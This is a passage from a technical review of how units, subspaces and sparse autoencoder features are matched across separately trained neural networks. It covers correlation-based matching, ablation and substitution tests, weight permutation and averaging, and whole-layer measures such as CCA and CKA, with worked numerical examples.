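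The evidence for the depth pattern is stronger, since the pattern also appeared for whole layers and for attention. Wu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that it may follow naturally from the way training sends corrections backwards from the output. When they froze the bottom layers and fine-tuned only the rest, they got comparable accuracy in less time, so the tasks evidently didn't require the bottom layers to change. However, these were short classification tasks on models from 2018 and 2019, and the same layers may not change when a current model continues its pretraining on new text or is trained with reinforcement learning.

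In the later study *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott used a much smaller model, a one-layer transformer trained on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on simple stories and another on the programming language Lua, then merged the two copies. They used sparse autoencoders to study which features emerged, disappeared or persisted. Features from separately trained autoencoders have no common numbering, so they must be matched before they can be tracked, whereas the units of a fine-tuned copy keep their original indices.

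Merging depends on that shared index. Horn and Elliott used spherical linear interpolation, which moves along an arc from one copy's weights to the other's, and it combines the weights of unit 17 in one copy with those of unit 17 in the other. This makes sense as long as both units still do roughly what their common ancestor did. If the same-index correlation between the two copies is low, the merged unit is likely to blend two different responses. If the maximum correlations are nonetheless high, reordering one copy's units before merging may help.

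## Testing whether matched units do the same job

A high correlation between two units doesn't show that they do the same job, because units with identical activations can still push the output in opposite directions, as with outgoing weights of 3 and −3. Comparing the outgoing weights directly is difficult because they lead to units in the next layer, which have no common numbering across the networks either. The networks' outputs can be matched directly if, for example, both are image classifiers that use the same classes. One can then ablate a unit in one network and its partner in the other, record how the score for each class changes on every picture, and correlate the two sets of changes. For two units with identical activations and outgoing weights of 3 and −3 to a single output, that correlation is −1. Published ablations of matched units test the simpler question of whether units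 with good counterparts matter more to their own network.

### Ablating the best-matched units

Bau and colleagues ranked the 500 units in the top encoder layer of an English-to-Spanish translation network by MaxCorr, the highest absolute correlation with any unit in their 17 other networks. After running the encoder as usual, they set some of these units to zero at every word and had the decoder translate from the rest. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference.

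Erasing the 50 units ranked highest by MaxCorr reduced BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the 50 ranked lowest reduced it by only 2 to 3. Ranking by MinCorr gave a similar result, as did ranking units by how well a weighted sum of another network's units predicts them. In the other language pairs, erasing the units ranked highest by MaxCorr also reduced BLEU more than erasing the lowest-ranked ones.

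This large difference supports the idea that shared units matter more. But a unit that barely varies will tend to have weak correlations, because much of its variation is noise. Setting it to zero will also tend to do little harm. Some of the lowest-ranked units may have been like this. Comparing highly ranked units with low-ranked ones of similar variance and outgoing weights would distinguish the two explanations. The ablations of universal units by Nandan and colleagues need the same control.

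The experiment also does not show that matched units are interchangeable, because it never involves the partners. Erasing the 50 units would have lowered the score by just as many points if every partner had a completely different effect in its own network.

The value that replaces the activation matters too. A unit with a constant activation of 5 carries no information, yet setting it to zero changes the input to the next layer by five times its outgoing weights. Setting each unit to its mean activation avoids this change.

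### What the top units responded to

Bau and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in activation the word's position explains, and how much its identity explains, for the ten highest-ranked units in the English-to-Spanish network. They did the same for directions ranked by SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), each of which combines many units. The table gives the number of units or directions for which either position or identity explains more than half of the variance.

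| Ranking | Position | Word identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MinCorr | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction from a weighted sum | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA directions | 1 | 9 | 0 |

MinCorr ranks a unit highly only if it has a counterpart in every network, including the three that only reproduce English, and all 18 networks can use position. A unit can therefore rank highly because it tracks a very basic signal that the networks share. Bau and colleagues suggest that information about the current word is usually spread over several units, which would explain why the methods that combine units find more of it. Erasing five SVCCA directions lowered BLEU by 15 points, about as much as erasing 50 units.

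MaxCorr also gave high ranks to units with more specific roles. In each of the 15 translation networks, Bau and colleagues found the unit that best predicts whether a word is inside brackets or quotation marks. Twelve of these 15 units ranked in the top 30 of the 500 in their network. Other highly ranked units responded to month names, to the first word of a noun phrase, or to numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere.

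The English-to-Arabic tense unit is positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. It responds correctly to irregular forms such as "held", so it doesn't depend on endings alone, but it also responds weakly to plural nouns such as "videos". In 9 of the 15 translation networks, the tense unit or its best counterpart is the best single predictor of tense.

### Controlling the translation

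Bau and colleagues then tried to change translations by setting units to chosen values. For each grammatical property, they picked the units that best predict that property in the translated word, and chose the new value from the units' average activations for the two alternatives, such as past and present. The results are for translation into Spanish:

| Change | Units modified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
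| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Singular or plural | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Many of the failed attempts partly succeeded. When the aim was to change the present tense to the past, 42% of the verbs aligned with a word in neither tense. The best setting for changing tense lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points.

These success rates show that single units can influence the translation, but they don't test matching, because Bau and colleagues selected the units by prediction rather than by correlation with other networks. In an example that comes closer to such a test, they translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into five languages while changing the tense unit of the English-to-Arabic network or one of its counterparts, and got the present tense in all five.

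| Target language | Sign of correlation with the Arabic tense unit | Value that gave the present tense |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Positive | +10 |
| Spanish | Positive | 0 (−3 gave the imperfect) |
| French | Negative | −20 |
| Russian | Negative | −1 |
| Chinese | Negative | −50 |

In the French, Russian and Chinese networks, where the counterpart correlates negatively with the Arabic unit, setting the counterpart to a negative value produced the present tense. In Spanish, where the correlation is positive, raising the value from −3 to 0 changed the verb from the imperfect to the present. We would expect this if units that respond to the same thing also have the same effect.

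This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single sentence, and Bau and colleagues describe their examples as cherry-picked. The values +10, −20 and −50 also cannot occur in normal use, because an LSTM unit's activation always lies between −1 and 1. Setting the activation so far outside this range may produce an effect that the unit doesn't have when the network translates on its own.

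### Redundancy and unused information

Ablation can miss a unit's role if another unit does the same work. Suppose two duplicate units *a* and *b* both have an activation of 1 at every full stop, and the next layer computes the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*. Ablating both units reduces the result to 0, but ablating either one alone leaves it at 1, so neither seems to matter. If another network has only one full-stop unit, ablating it will have a large effect, and the matched units will seem to have different roles even though they do the same job. Erasing groups of units, as Bau and colleagues did, is less likely to miss such roles, but it doesn't show which units in the group were responsible.

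In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found that ablation had surprisingly little effect. In most cases they could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in multilingual BERT's word vectors to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing errors in the predicted words. Some of the information in those coordinates may also exist elsewhere in the vector, and some may never affect the prediction.

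For Spanish gender, Antverg and Belinkov found that shifting 50 coordinates in layer 2 had a much larger effect than setting them to zero. When they shifted the coordinates from their average for one gender towards their average for the other, the model got 49% of words wrong, and in 37% of all cases it predicted the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same coordinates to zero caused errors on only 1% of words, and never produced the right word in the wrong gender. Part of the gap comes from the size of the shift, which was up to eight times the difference between the averages. Still, a small effect from setting a unit to zero is poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

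Their paper is mainly a warning about how researchers decide which units matter. Researchers commonly train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as tense from the activations, and use it to rank the units. They then judge the ranking by how well the same probe does with only the top units. This confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In some, one probe did better with a reversed ranking, which put the least informative units first, than another probe did with its own best ranking.

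MaxCorr avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a probe. But the second warning, that a unit can encode information the network doesn't use, does apply to it. Antverg and Belinkov compared two probe-based rankings with a simple one that orders coordinates by their difference in average activation, largest first. One of the probe-based rankings came from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), which also proposes finding important units by correlation between networks. The simple ranking was usually worse at prediction, but in most cases it was better at finding coordinates that change the model's output. For English tense in layer 2, shifting the simple ranking's top 30 coordinates changed the tense and nothing else in 38% of predictions. One probe-based ranking needed 60 coordinates to reach 39%, and the other needed 150 to reach 26%.

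The counterparts of the tense unit predict tense well, so they encode it, but only an intervention can show that the networks use them to choose the tense of the translation.

### Substituting the partner's activation

Another test replaces a unit's activation with its partner's and measures how much worse the network performs. This kind of intervention is common within a single network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines activation patching as substituting some or all of the activity at an intermediate layer, from a single unit to the whole layer.

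*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) tried to transfer a count between two sequences in a recurrent network by copying one unit's activation from one sequence to the other. It aimed to show that this works worse than copying rotated directions, which can combine several units. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) replaced one unit's activations over a whole recording with those the same unit produced in a different mode of speech. Both experiments copied activations between inputs but kept the same network and unit, so replacing a unit with its match from another network is best treated as a proposal.

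To carry it out, run networks A and B on the same input. Rescale the activation *y* of unit *j* in B to predict the activation of its partner *i* in A:

$$\hat{x}_i=\mu_i+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j}\,(y_j-\mu_j)$$

Estimate the means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ on separate data. Put the predicted value in place of unit *i*'s activation, let network A finish its computation, and record the loss. Then compare it with the original loss and with the loss when unit *i* is fixed at its mean:

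$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{partner}}}{L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.00, fixing the unit's activation at its mean raises the loss to 3.10, and using the partner's activation instead gives 3.02. The partner then recovers 80% of the lost performance.

At a correlation of ρ, the rescaled activation explains a share ρ² of unit *i*'s variance, so if the loss grows in proportion to the squared error, the partner should recover about ρ². For ρ = 0.9 that is 81%, close to the result in the example. If the partner recovered only 30%, the two units' activations would differ mostly on inputs where network A depends on unit *i*. Leaving the factor ρ out of the rescaling is a mistake for weaker matches, because at a correlation of 0.5 the average squared error would be as large as with the fixed mean.

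Substitution tests whether differences between two units' responses matter to the receiving network, but not what unit *j* does in its own network. If the units have the same activations but outgoing weights of 3 and −3, each can replace the other perfectly even though their effects are opposite. A separate comparison of their effects is therefore still necessary.

Redundancy is a problem here too, because if fixing unit *i* at its mean doesn't raise the loss, the partner has nothing to recover. Averaging the loss can also hide rare differences, as with the two "bank" units that correlate at 0.99, so it helps to measure the loss separately on the inputs where the two activations differ most.

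### Permuting and averaging the weights

Averaging two networks' weights, unlike substitution, involves both the incoming and the outgoing weights of every unit. The experimenter first reorders one network's units so that each has the same number as its partner in the other network, then averages the two sets of weights and measures the loss of the resulting network.

The two-unit network from the start of the report, *y* = 3 ReLU(2*x* − 1) − ReLU(4 − *x*), shows why the order matters. Take a copy with its two units swapped. The copy computes the same function, but averaging it with the original without reordering gives

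$$y=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x+1.5)$$

At *x* = 0, the average network produces 3, while both originals produce −4. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging recovers the original network exactly.

Researchers used activations to align networks for this purpose before the method became well known. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) describes each unit by its activations on a fixed batch of data, and uses these activations to match units across networks trained from different random starts. The best-known work is *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). The survey *Model Merging* (2026) still presents activation matching as a natural way to align two models.

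For activation matching, Ainsworth and colleagues use an assignment algorithm that works one layer at a time and finds the one-to-one pairing of units with the smallest squared difference between partners' activations. They report that matching by correlation worked equally well. They also tried matching by weights, which needs no data, and a much slower method that learns the permutation by reducing the loss of the averaged network.

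They measured success by the loss barrier, which covers all weighted averages of the two networks and not only the midpoint:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\,\theta_A+\lambda\,\pi(\theta_B)\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

For fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, matching by weights left a barrier between networks of standard width, but the barrier shrank as the networks became wider and vanished for wide ResNets. For two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier by 67%.

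### Why the pairing must be one-to-one

A permuted network has the same loss as the original, however bad the pairing is. Semi-matching doesn't guarantee this because several units can share a partner. If both units of a two-unit network A correlate best with unit 1 of the example network, the "permuted" network contains unit 1 twice and unit 2 not at all:

$$y=6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$$

At *x* = 2, this network produces 18 instead of 7, before any averaging. Dividing unit 1's outgoing weight between the copies would correct the double counting, but unit 2's contribution would still be missing.

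Averaging two units can fail even when they are a perfect one-to-one match, if their scales differ. In the earlier rescaling example, unit 1's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight went from 2, −1 and 3 to 20, −10 and 0.3 without changing the output. Averaging the two versions gives 11, −5.5 and 1.65, which makes the unit's contribution about three times as large as it should be. With ReLU units, rescaling the partner before averaging can correct this.

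### Units that keep their numbers across runs

Reordering is unnecessary if training puts the same feature on the same unit every time. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call this neuron identifiability and studied when it occurs. They used networks in which each weight matrix is

$$W_{\text{eff}}=F+D\odot W$$

Only *W* changes during training. *F* and *D* are fixed and identical in every run, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If *F* makes unit 17 respond strongly to one kind of input, unit 17 would need large trained weights to learn unit 60's feature instead. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so each feature tends to end up in the unit that can represent it with the smallest trained weights.

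To test this, Bürgin and colleagues trained pairs of such networks and calculated the total Pearson correlation between matched units under the best permutation, the original numbering and random permutations. With large enough fixed weights, the original numbering gave almost as high a total as the best permutation, and both gave much higher totals than random permutations. Averaging the networks without reordering their units then worked for fully connected networks on handwritten digits, and to some degree for ResNets on CIFAR-10.

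Bürgin and colleagues fixed a selection of weights at zero, which meant that swapping two units could change the network's function, but averaging networks without reordering their units still failed. Their explanation is that units can often get the missing information from other inputs. For example, a unit with no connection to one pixel may still get information about its brightness from correlated pixels, so the same feature can still end up on many different units.

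The data matter for the same reason. In an experiment with artificial data and large fixed weights, averaging two networks without reordering reduced accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 dimensions, 15.7 points for 8 and 6.1 for 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend agrees with their theory, which predicts that swapping units reduces accuracy only slightly when the data vary in few dimensions.

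These networks also show that successful averaging doesn't always mean that training found the same solution twice. With large fixed weights, the units match partly because both networks contain the same numbers from the start. Bürgin and colleagues argue that stronger built-in preferences leave the network less freedom to learn other features.

### What the loss after averaging says about the pairs

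For ordinary networks, a low loss after averaging is better evidence than correlation alone that matched units do the same job. If many matched units had opposite outgoing weights, averaging would cancel their contributions and the loss would probably rise. But the loss measures the whole network, so it can stay low even if only the most important pairs are matched correctly, especially in wide networks with many redundant units.

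One could test a particular pair of matched units by swapping partners with another pair in the same layer, averaging the networks again, and checking whether the loss rises. If it doesn't, the merged network's low loss is no evidence that the two units in the original pair do the same job.

It also helps to measure accuracy, because a merged network can make more mistakes than the originals and still have a lower loss if its confidence is better calibrated. Ainsworth and colleagues merged five networks trained on handwritten digits. The merged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% instead of 98.5% to 98.7%.

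A high loss is harder to interpret, since differences in scale or a poor choice of permutation can cause it. Two networks may also have the same features in different layers. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small networks that both check whether one coordinate of a point is negative and the other positive. One network checks the first coordinate in its second layer, and the other network checks it in its first layer. Both classify every point correctly, but averaging them produces a loss barrier however the units within each layer are reordered. Searching all layers for each unit's best match can reveal when networks have the same feature in different layers.

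## When the information is shared but no single unit matches

Even a search through every layer will find no good match if one network keeps a feature in a single unit and the other divides it among several. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, *f* and *g*, and network B has one unit for their sum and one for their difference:

| Input | *f* | *g* | *f* + *g* | *f* − *g* |
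|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Every correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B has a magnitude of 1/√2, or 0.71, so no pairing rule can find anything better. Yet half the sum plus half the difference is exactly *f*, and half the sum minus half the difference is exactly *g*. The next layer of network B can use either feature as easily as network A can, with two weights instead of one. (A ReLU layer can hold these values too, if its biases are large enough to keep them above zero.)

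With more units, the correlations get weaker. If *k* uncorrelated, standardised units *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>k</sub> share a feature evenly, then

$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j,\qquad \rho(f,b_j)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The maximum correlation is 0.5 for four units, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred, although the weighted sum reproduces *f* perfectly in each case. A low maximum correlation shows that no single candidate correlates strongly with the unit. Finding out whether the other network has the same information requires looking at several units together.

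### Predicting a unit from several others

Li and colleagues did this for their image classifiers by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of another. They used the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{\text{inputs}}\Big(y-\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

Here *y* is the unit to predict and the *x*<sub>i</sub> are the units of the other network. A larger λ pushes more weights to zero, so the prediction uses fewer units. If accuracy hardly falls as λ rises, a few units can predict *y* nearly as well as the whole layer can.

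In the first convolutional layer, Li and colleagues measured an error of 0.170 without a penalty and 0.172 with a penalty of λ = 0.001. At a slightly larger λ, the error was 0.235 and each prediction used an average of 4.7 of the 96 units. In the second layer, the error rose from 0.372 without a penalty to 0.392 at λ = 0.001, where each prediction used an average of 2.5 of the 256 units.

The second layer's predictions use fewer units but are less accurate, so the smaller number doesn't mean that its units correspond more closely. The heaviest penalty gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer, probably the same as predicting each unit's average. Using 4.7 units reduces that error by a little over half in the first layer, while using 2.5 units reduces it by only about a quarter in the second. Using all the second-layer units reduces it little further, so most of the variation in a typical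 second-layer unit remains unexplained.

Predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues didn't fully understand why. Part of the reason seems to be the fitting. In the fifth layer, the error was 0.484 without a penalty but 0.436 with λ = 0.001, although the unpenalised fit could have reached the same weights. Either the fit hadn't finished after 4,500 steps or it had fitted noise. The results for these layers therefore provide little evidence about whether the networks share information.

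Li and colleagues concluded from the first two layers that the networks mix a local code, in which one unit carries a feature, with a slightly distributed code, in which a few units share it. A fully distributed code would have required many units for each prediction.

Wu and colleagues also compared language models with mixedsim, a measure that has no such penalty. It fits each unit in one layer with a weighted sum of the other layer's units, then averages the quality of the fit over the units. In the sum-and-difference example, mixedsim gives a perfect score, while neuronsim, the average maximum correlation, gives 0.71. Like neuronsim, mixedsim depends on the direction of the comparison. If one layer contains only *f* and another contains *f* and *g*, the larger layer predicts the smaller one perfectly, but *f* does not help predict *g*.

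Regression with many units also fits chance patterns. A thousand unrelated units, fitted on 10,000 independent inputs, will explain about 10% of a unit's variance, which means a correlation of 0.32 between prediction and activation. With as many units as inputs, the fit is usually perfect, so testing the weights on new documents or pictures matters even more here than for single pairs.

### Matching subspaces

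Predicting units one at a time doesn't show which groups of units correspond. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, defined a match between groups. They treat each unit's activations over all inputs as a vector, **z**. The span of a group is everything that weighted sums of its vectors can produce. Group *X* in one network matches group *Y* in the other if each unit lies close to the span of the opposite group:

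$$\mathrm{dist}\big(\mathbf{z}_x,\mathrm{span}(Y)\big)\le\varepsilon\lVert\mathbf{z}_x\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{dist}\big(\mathbf{z}_y,\mathrm{span}(X)\big)\le\varepsilon\lVert\mathbf{z}_y\rVert$$

for every *x* in *X* and every *y* in *Y*. The tolerance ε is the largest allowed error as a fraction of the vector's length. In the sum-and-difference example, the two pairs of units match exactly, with ε = 0, but no single unit matches another.

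The maximum match is the largest pair of groups that meets this condition. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the units and repeatedly removes any that the other group can't reproduce, until none are left to remove. The similarity of two layers is the share of their units that remain. Wang and colleagues also look for simple matches, which aren't combinations of smaller matches. Many one-to-one simple matches would mean that the networks agree at the level of single units.

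Wang and colleagues trained groups of five VGG or ResNet image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For most convolutional layers, the maximum match was very small, and in deep networks it was almost empty. Layers near the input and output were more similar, but contained few small simple matches. In one layer close to the output, the simple matches had roughly 85 to 110 units. According to Wang and colleagues, layers near the output are more similar because accurate networks must produce similar answers.

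This study sets a much stricter standard for a match than Li and colleagues did, which helps explain why its results seem to contradict their finding that many units have close counterparts. With ε = 0.3 and activations that average zero, the other group must explain at least 91% of a unit's variance. A pair of units with a correlation of 0.9 fails on its own, because each explains only 81% of the other's variance. Even in the first layer of Li and colleagues' networks, the unpenalised prediction left about a third of the error, so the average unit there would fail too. Removing one unit can also push others below the threshold, which shrinks the match further.

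Wang and colleagues left open whether separately trained networks learn completely different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor way to measure similarity. The strict tolerance makes the first explanation hard to defend. Their experiments do show that units matching poorly one by one don't always match well as groups.

### What CCA and CKA ignore

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare whole layers without matching individual units. CCA finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until there are as many pairs as units in the smaller layer. One common score is the average of these correlations. Because the weights can take any values, the score stays the same under any invertible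 linear transformation of either layer, including rotation and stretching some directions more than others.

CKA ignores rotations, reflections and a change of scale that affects the whole layer equally, as Khosla and Williams note, but not uneven stretching. For activation matrices *X* and *Y* with one row per input and every column centred on zero, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

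where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries in a matrix. The numerator therefore combines the covariances of all pairs of units across the two networks. In the sum-and-difference example, there are four covariances of 1 or −1, whose squares add up to 4. The denominator is √2 × 2√2 = 4, so the CKA is 1.

The following cases show how much the measures can differ. All units are uncorrelated unless the two networks share them, and each has variance 1 before the scaling shown.

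| Network A | Network B | One-to-one matching | Average CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, *g* | *f* + *g*, *f* − *g* | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| *f*, *g* | *f*, *g*/1000 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10*f* and 99 other units | 10*f* and 99 different units | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the networks share only one feature, but CKA is almost perfect because that feature accounts for half of each layer's variance and squaring gives it even more weight. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that comparisons of brains or networks may similarly show high alignment between systems that agree on only some features, because networks tend to represent easier features more strongly.

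Wu and colleagues found high CKA but low unit-level scores between language models, which could fit either the first row or the last. The first row is more likely, because mixedsim gave the highest similarities between models, whereas in the last row it would be as low as unit matching. The last row is still a real possibility, because the residual stream has a few coordinates with extreme values.

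### Why unit axes still matter

If networks often share information without sharing units, the unit axes may be arbitrary, with only the geometry of the whole layer mattering. Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's axes while keeping the other's fixed. For a random rotation *Q*, they calculated the fractional rotation *Q*<sup>α</sup>, which does nothing at α = 0 and applies the full rotation at α = 1. CKA stays the same throughout. The soft matching score should also stay roughly the same if the original axes are no better than random ones.

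The soft matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late convolutional layers of ResNet20 classifiers trained from different seeds. The same happened between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The axes of these networks therefore agree more than chance would predict, even when the architecture or the training data differ.

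Khosla and colleagues later found the same for networks trained on images or sound and for the sensory areas of the brain, according to de Varda and colleagues, who applied the same test to the residual streams of language models. Two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.30 between matched coordinates, higher than any pair of different models, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs. The researchers also matched model coordinates to brain scans of people reading sentences. A random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, with a drop for each of the 12 models in both experiments.

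Such results can occur even when single units match poorly. Suppose a layer has 512 uncorrelated units, four of which share a feature evenly. The feature's best correlation with a unit is 0.5. After a random rotation, all 512 axes carry a little of the feature, and the best correlation is only about 0.13. The original axes are clearly special, even though none carries the feature alone. De Varda and colleagues call the axes of language models "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

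### Matching sparse autoencoder features

If features lie along directions that combine several units, an obvious remedy is to find those directions in each network first and then match them. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It consists of an encoder that turns a layer's activations **x** into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder that reconstructs the activations from that list:

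$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=D\,\mathrm{TopK}(E\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{e})+\mathbf{d}$$

TopK keeps the largest *K* numbers and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the biases **e** and **d** to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Each entry of the long list is called a latent and has its own encoder weights and decoder direction. In the sum-and-difference example, if *f* and *g* are rarely active together, an autoencoder trained on network B could learn one latent for each. Latents have activations, as units do, so maximum correlation can also be used to match latents across networks.

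This works only if autoencoders find the same features each time. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They matched latents one to one by cosine similarity (how closely two directions align), once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

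Autoencoders with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller autoencoders on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine autoencoders for that Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each latent and tested how well the description predicted when the latent would fire. Features shared by more autoencoders scored better on average, but some unmatched ones also scored well. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description was right 86.5% of the time, but its similarity to its assigned partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10.

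Rotation between networks can't explain these mismatches, because both autoencoders read the same activations. The overlap increased when the autoencoders had fewer latents, had fewer latents active at once, or trained for longer. Replacing TopK with an older design that uses ReLU and penalises large activations also increased it. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used that older design with fewer latents and found more than 90% of features in common.

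Autoencoders can also bring back the problem they were meant to solve. A larger autoencoder may replace a general latent with several specific ones, each of which may correlate only weakly with the original. This is similar to replacing one unit that responds to ten words with ten units that each respond to one.

A comparison between networks should therefore include a second autoencoder for each network. Suppose that, by the same criterion, two autoencoders for the same network share 42% of their features and autoencoders for different networks share 35%. Most of the mismatch then comes from the autoencoders, so it would be wrong to say that 65% of the features are specific to one network. Paulo and Belrose's criterion can't be used here because it compares directions, and directions in different networks have no common axes. Correlations between the latents' activations can be used instead.

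### How far rotation explains the mismatch

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that separately trained transformers compute the same function but hold it in randomly rotated residual streams. The evidence comes from small transformers trained on bracket sequences and nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. McCann aligned pairs of models with orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation or reflection *R* that brings one model's activations closest to the other's:

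$$R=\arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert YQ-X\rVert_F$$

McCann then applied an autoencoder trained on one model to the activations of both, and correlated each latent's activations on the two. The ranges for Pythia-70M cover the different places in the residual stream:

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.01–0.08 | 0.25–0.44 |
| Share of latents above 0.5 | 0–8% | 15–51% |

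Rotation matters, since the same latents agree far better once the axes line up. But even at the best location, about half of them still have a correlation of 0.5 or less. The average correlation is 0.44, and a linear relationship of that strength explains only 19% of the variance. McCann acknowledges a remaining difference but concludes that rotation accounts for most of the mismatch. These numbers don't support that conclusion.

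The same paper's reconstruction results look stronger, but they may mainly show that the two models spread their variance in similar ways, not that they have the same features. After rotation, the autoencoder reconstructed the other Pythia models' activations with 85% to 99% of the variance explained, whereas without rotation it often did worse than predicting the average. But in the bracket models, the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same averages and covariances as real activations.

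The claim that the rotations are completely random is also doubtful. McCann reports that autoencoders trained separately on different Pythia models had very similar decoder directions, with an average best similarity above 0.9. If the models' axes differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best of about 4,000 directions would typically have a similarity below 0.2. The high similarity may have arisen because the autoencoders began with the same random weights and kept some of that resemblance. Paulo and Belrose suspect that shared starting weights produced the good matches in an earlier study of Gemma 2. De Varda and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for the original axes, which is also evidence against a completely random rotation.

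Truong and Phan compared five small networks trained on handwritten digits and found differences that rotation doesn't remove. They aligned the last hidden layers of each pair and transferred one network's final classification weights to the other. They could then tell which network the weights had come from by looking at the outputs on new images, in all 20 ordered pairs. The p-value was 0.0083, the smallest possible with five networks. The networks had been trained until their last layers had nearly the same simple geometry, so differences between ordinary networks might well be larger.

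Rotating the residual stream together with every matrix attached to it leaves each MLP unit's input and activation unchanged. Rotation therefore cannot explain why so few MLP units in GPT-2 are universal, and the cause must be something else, such as networks combining features differently within their units.

### When the same function has a different geometry

Whole-layer measures can also show a difference that doesn't matter for the task. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. In one version they are north, east, south and west, and in another they are halfway between these.

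Both versions encode the direction perfectly. Since ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(−*a*) = *a*, subtracting the activations of opposite units gives the two coordinates of the input. A simple change to the output weights corrects for the different orientation. If all directions are equally common and equally important, neither version is better.

Yet their similarity matrices differ. These matrices hold the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and CKA depends on them. For inputs pointing north, east, south and west, the first version activates a different unit each time, so any two different inputs have a similarity of 0. In the second version, each input activates two units at 0.71, and neighbouring inputs share one of them, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. Rotating the activation space preserves dot products, so no rotation turns one version into the other.

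On those four inputs, the CKA between the versions is 0.82. It rises to about 0.94 with inputs spread evenly around the whole circle, so part of the difference comes from the choice of inputs. Unit matching is affected more, with a best correlation of only 0.59 for each unit. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same kind of dependence in networks trained on images, where the symmetry was less obvious. How much it affects comparisons of large language models is unknown, since text has no equally simple symmetry.

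### Choosing and combining the measures

Unit matching is the natural starting point for questions about a particular unit, such as whether an ablation in one network has an equivalent in another. If the score is low, using a LASSO to predict the unit from the other network's units shows whether a small group does better. Plotting the accuracy on new data against the number of units used helps, because a sharp improvement from one unit to three can be missed if only one value of λ is tried.

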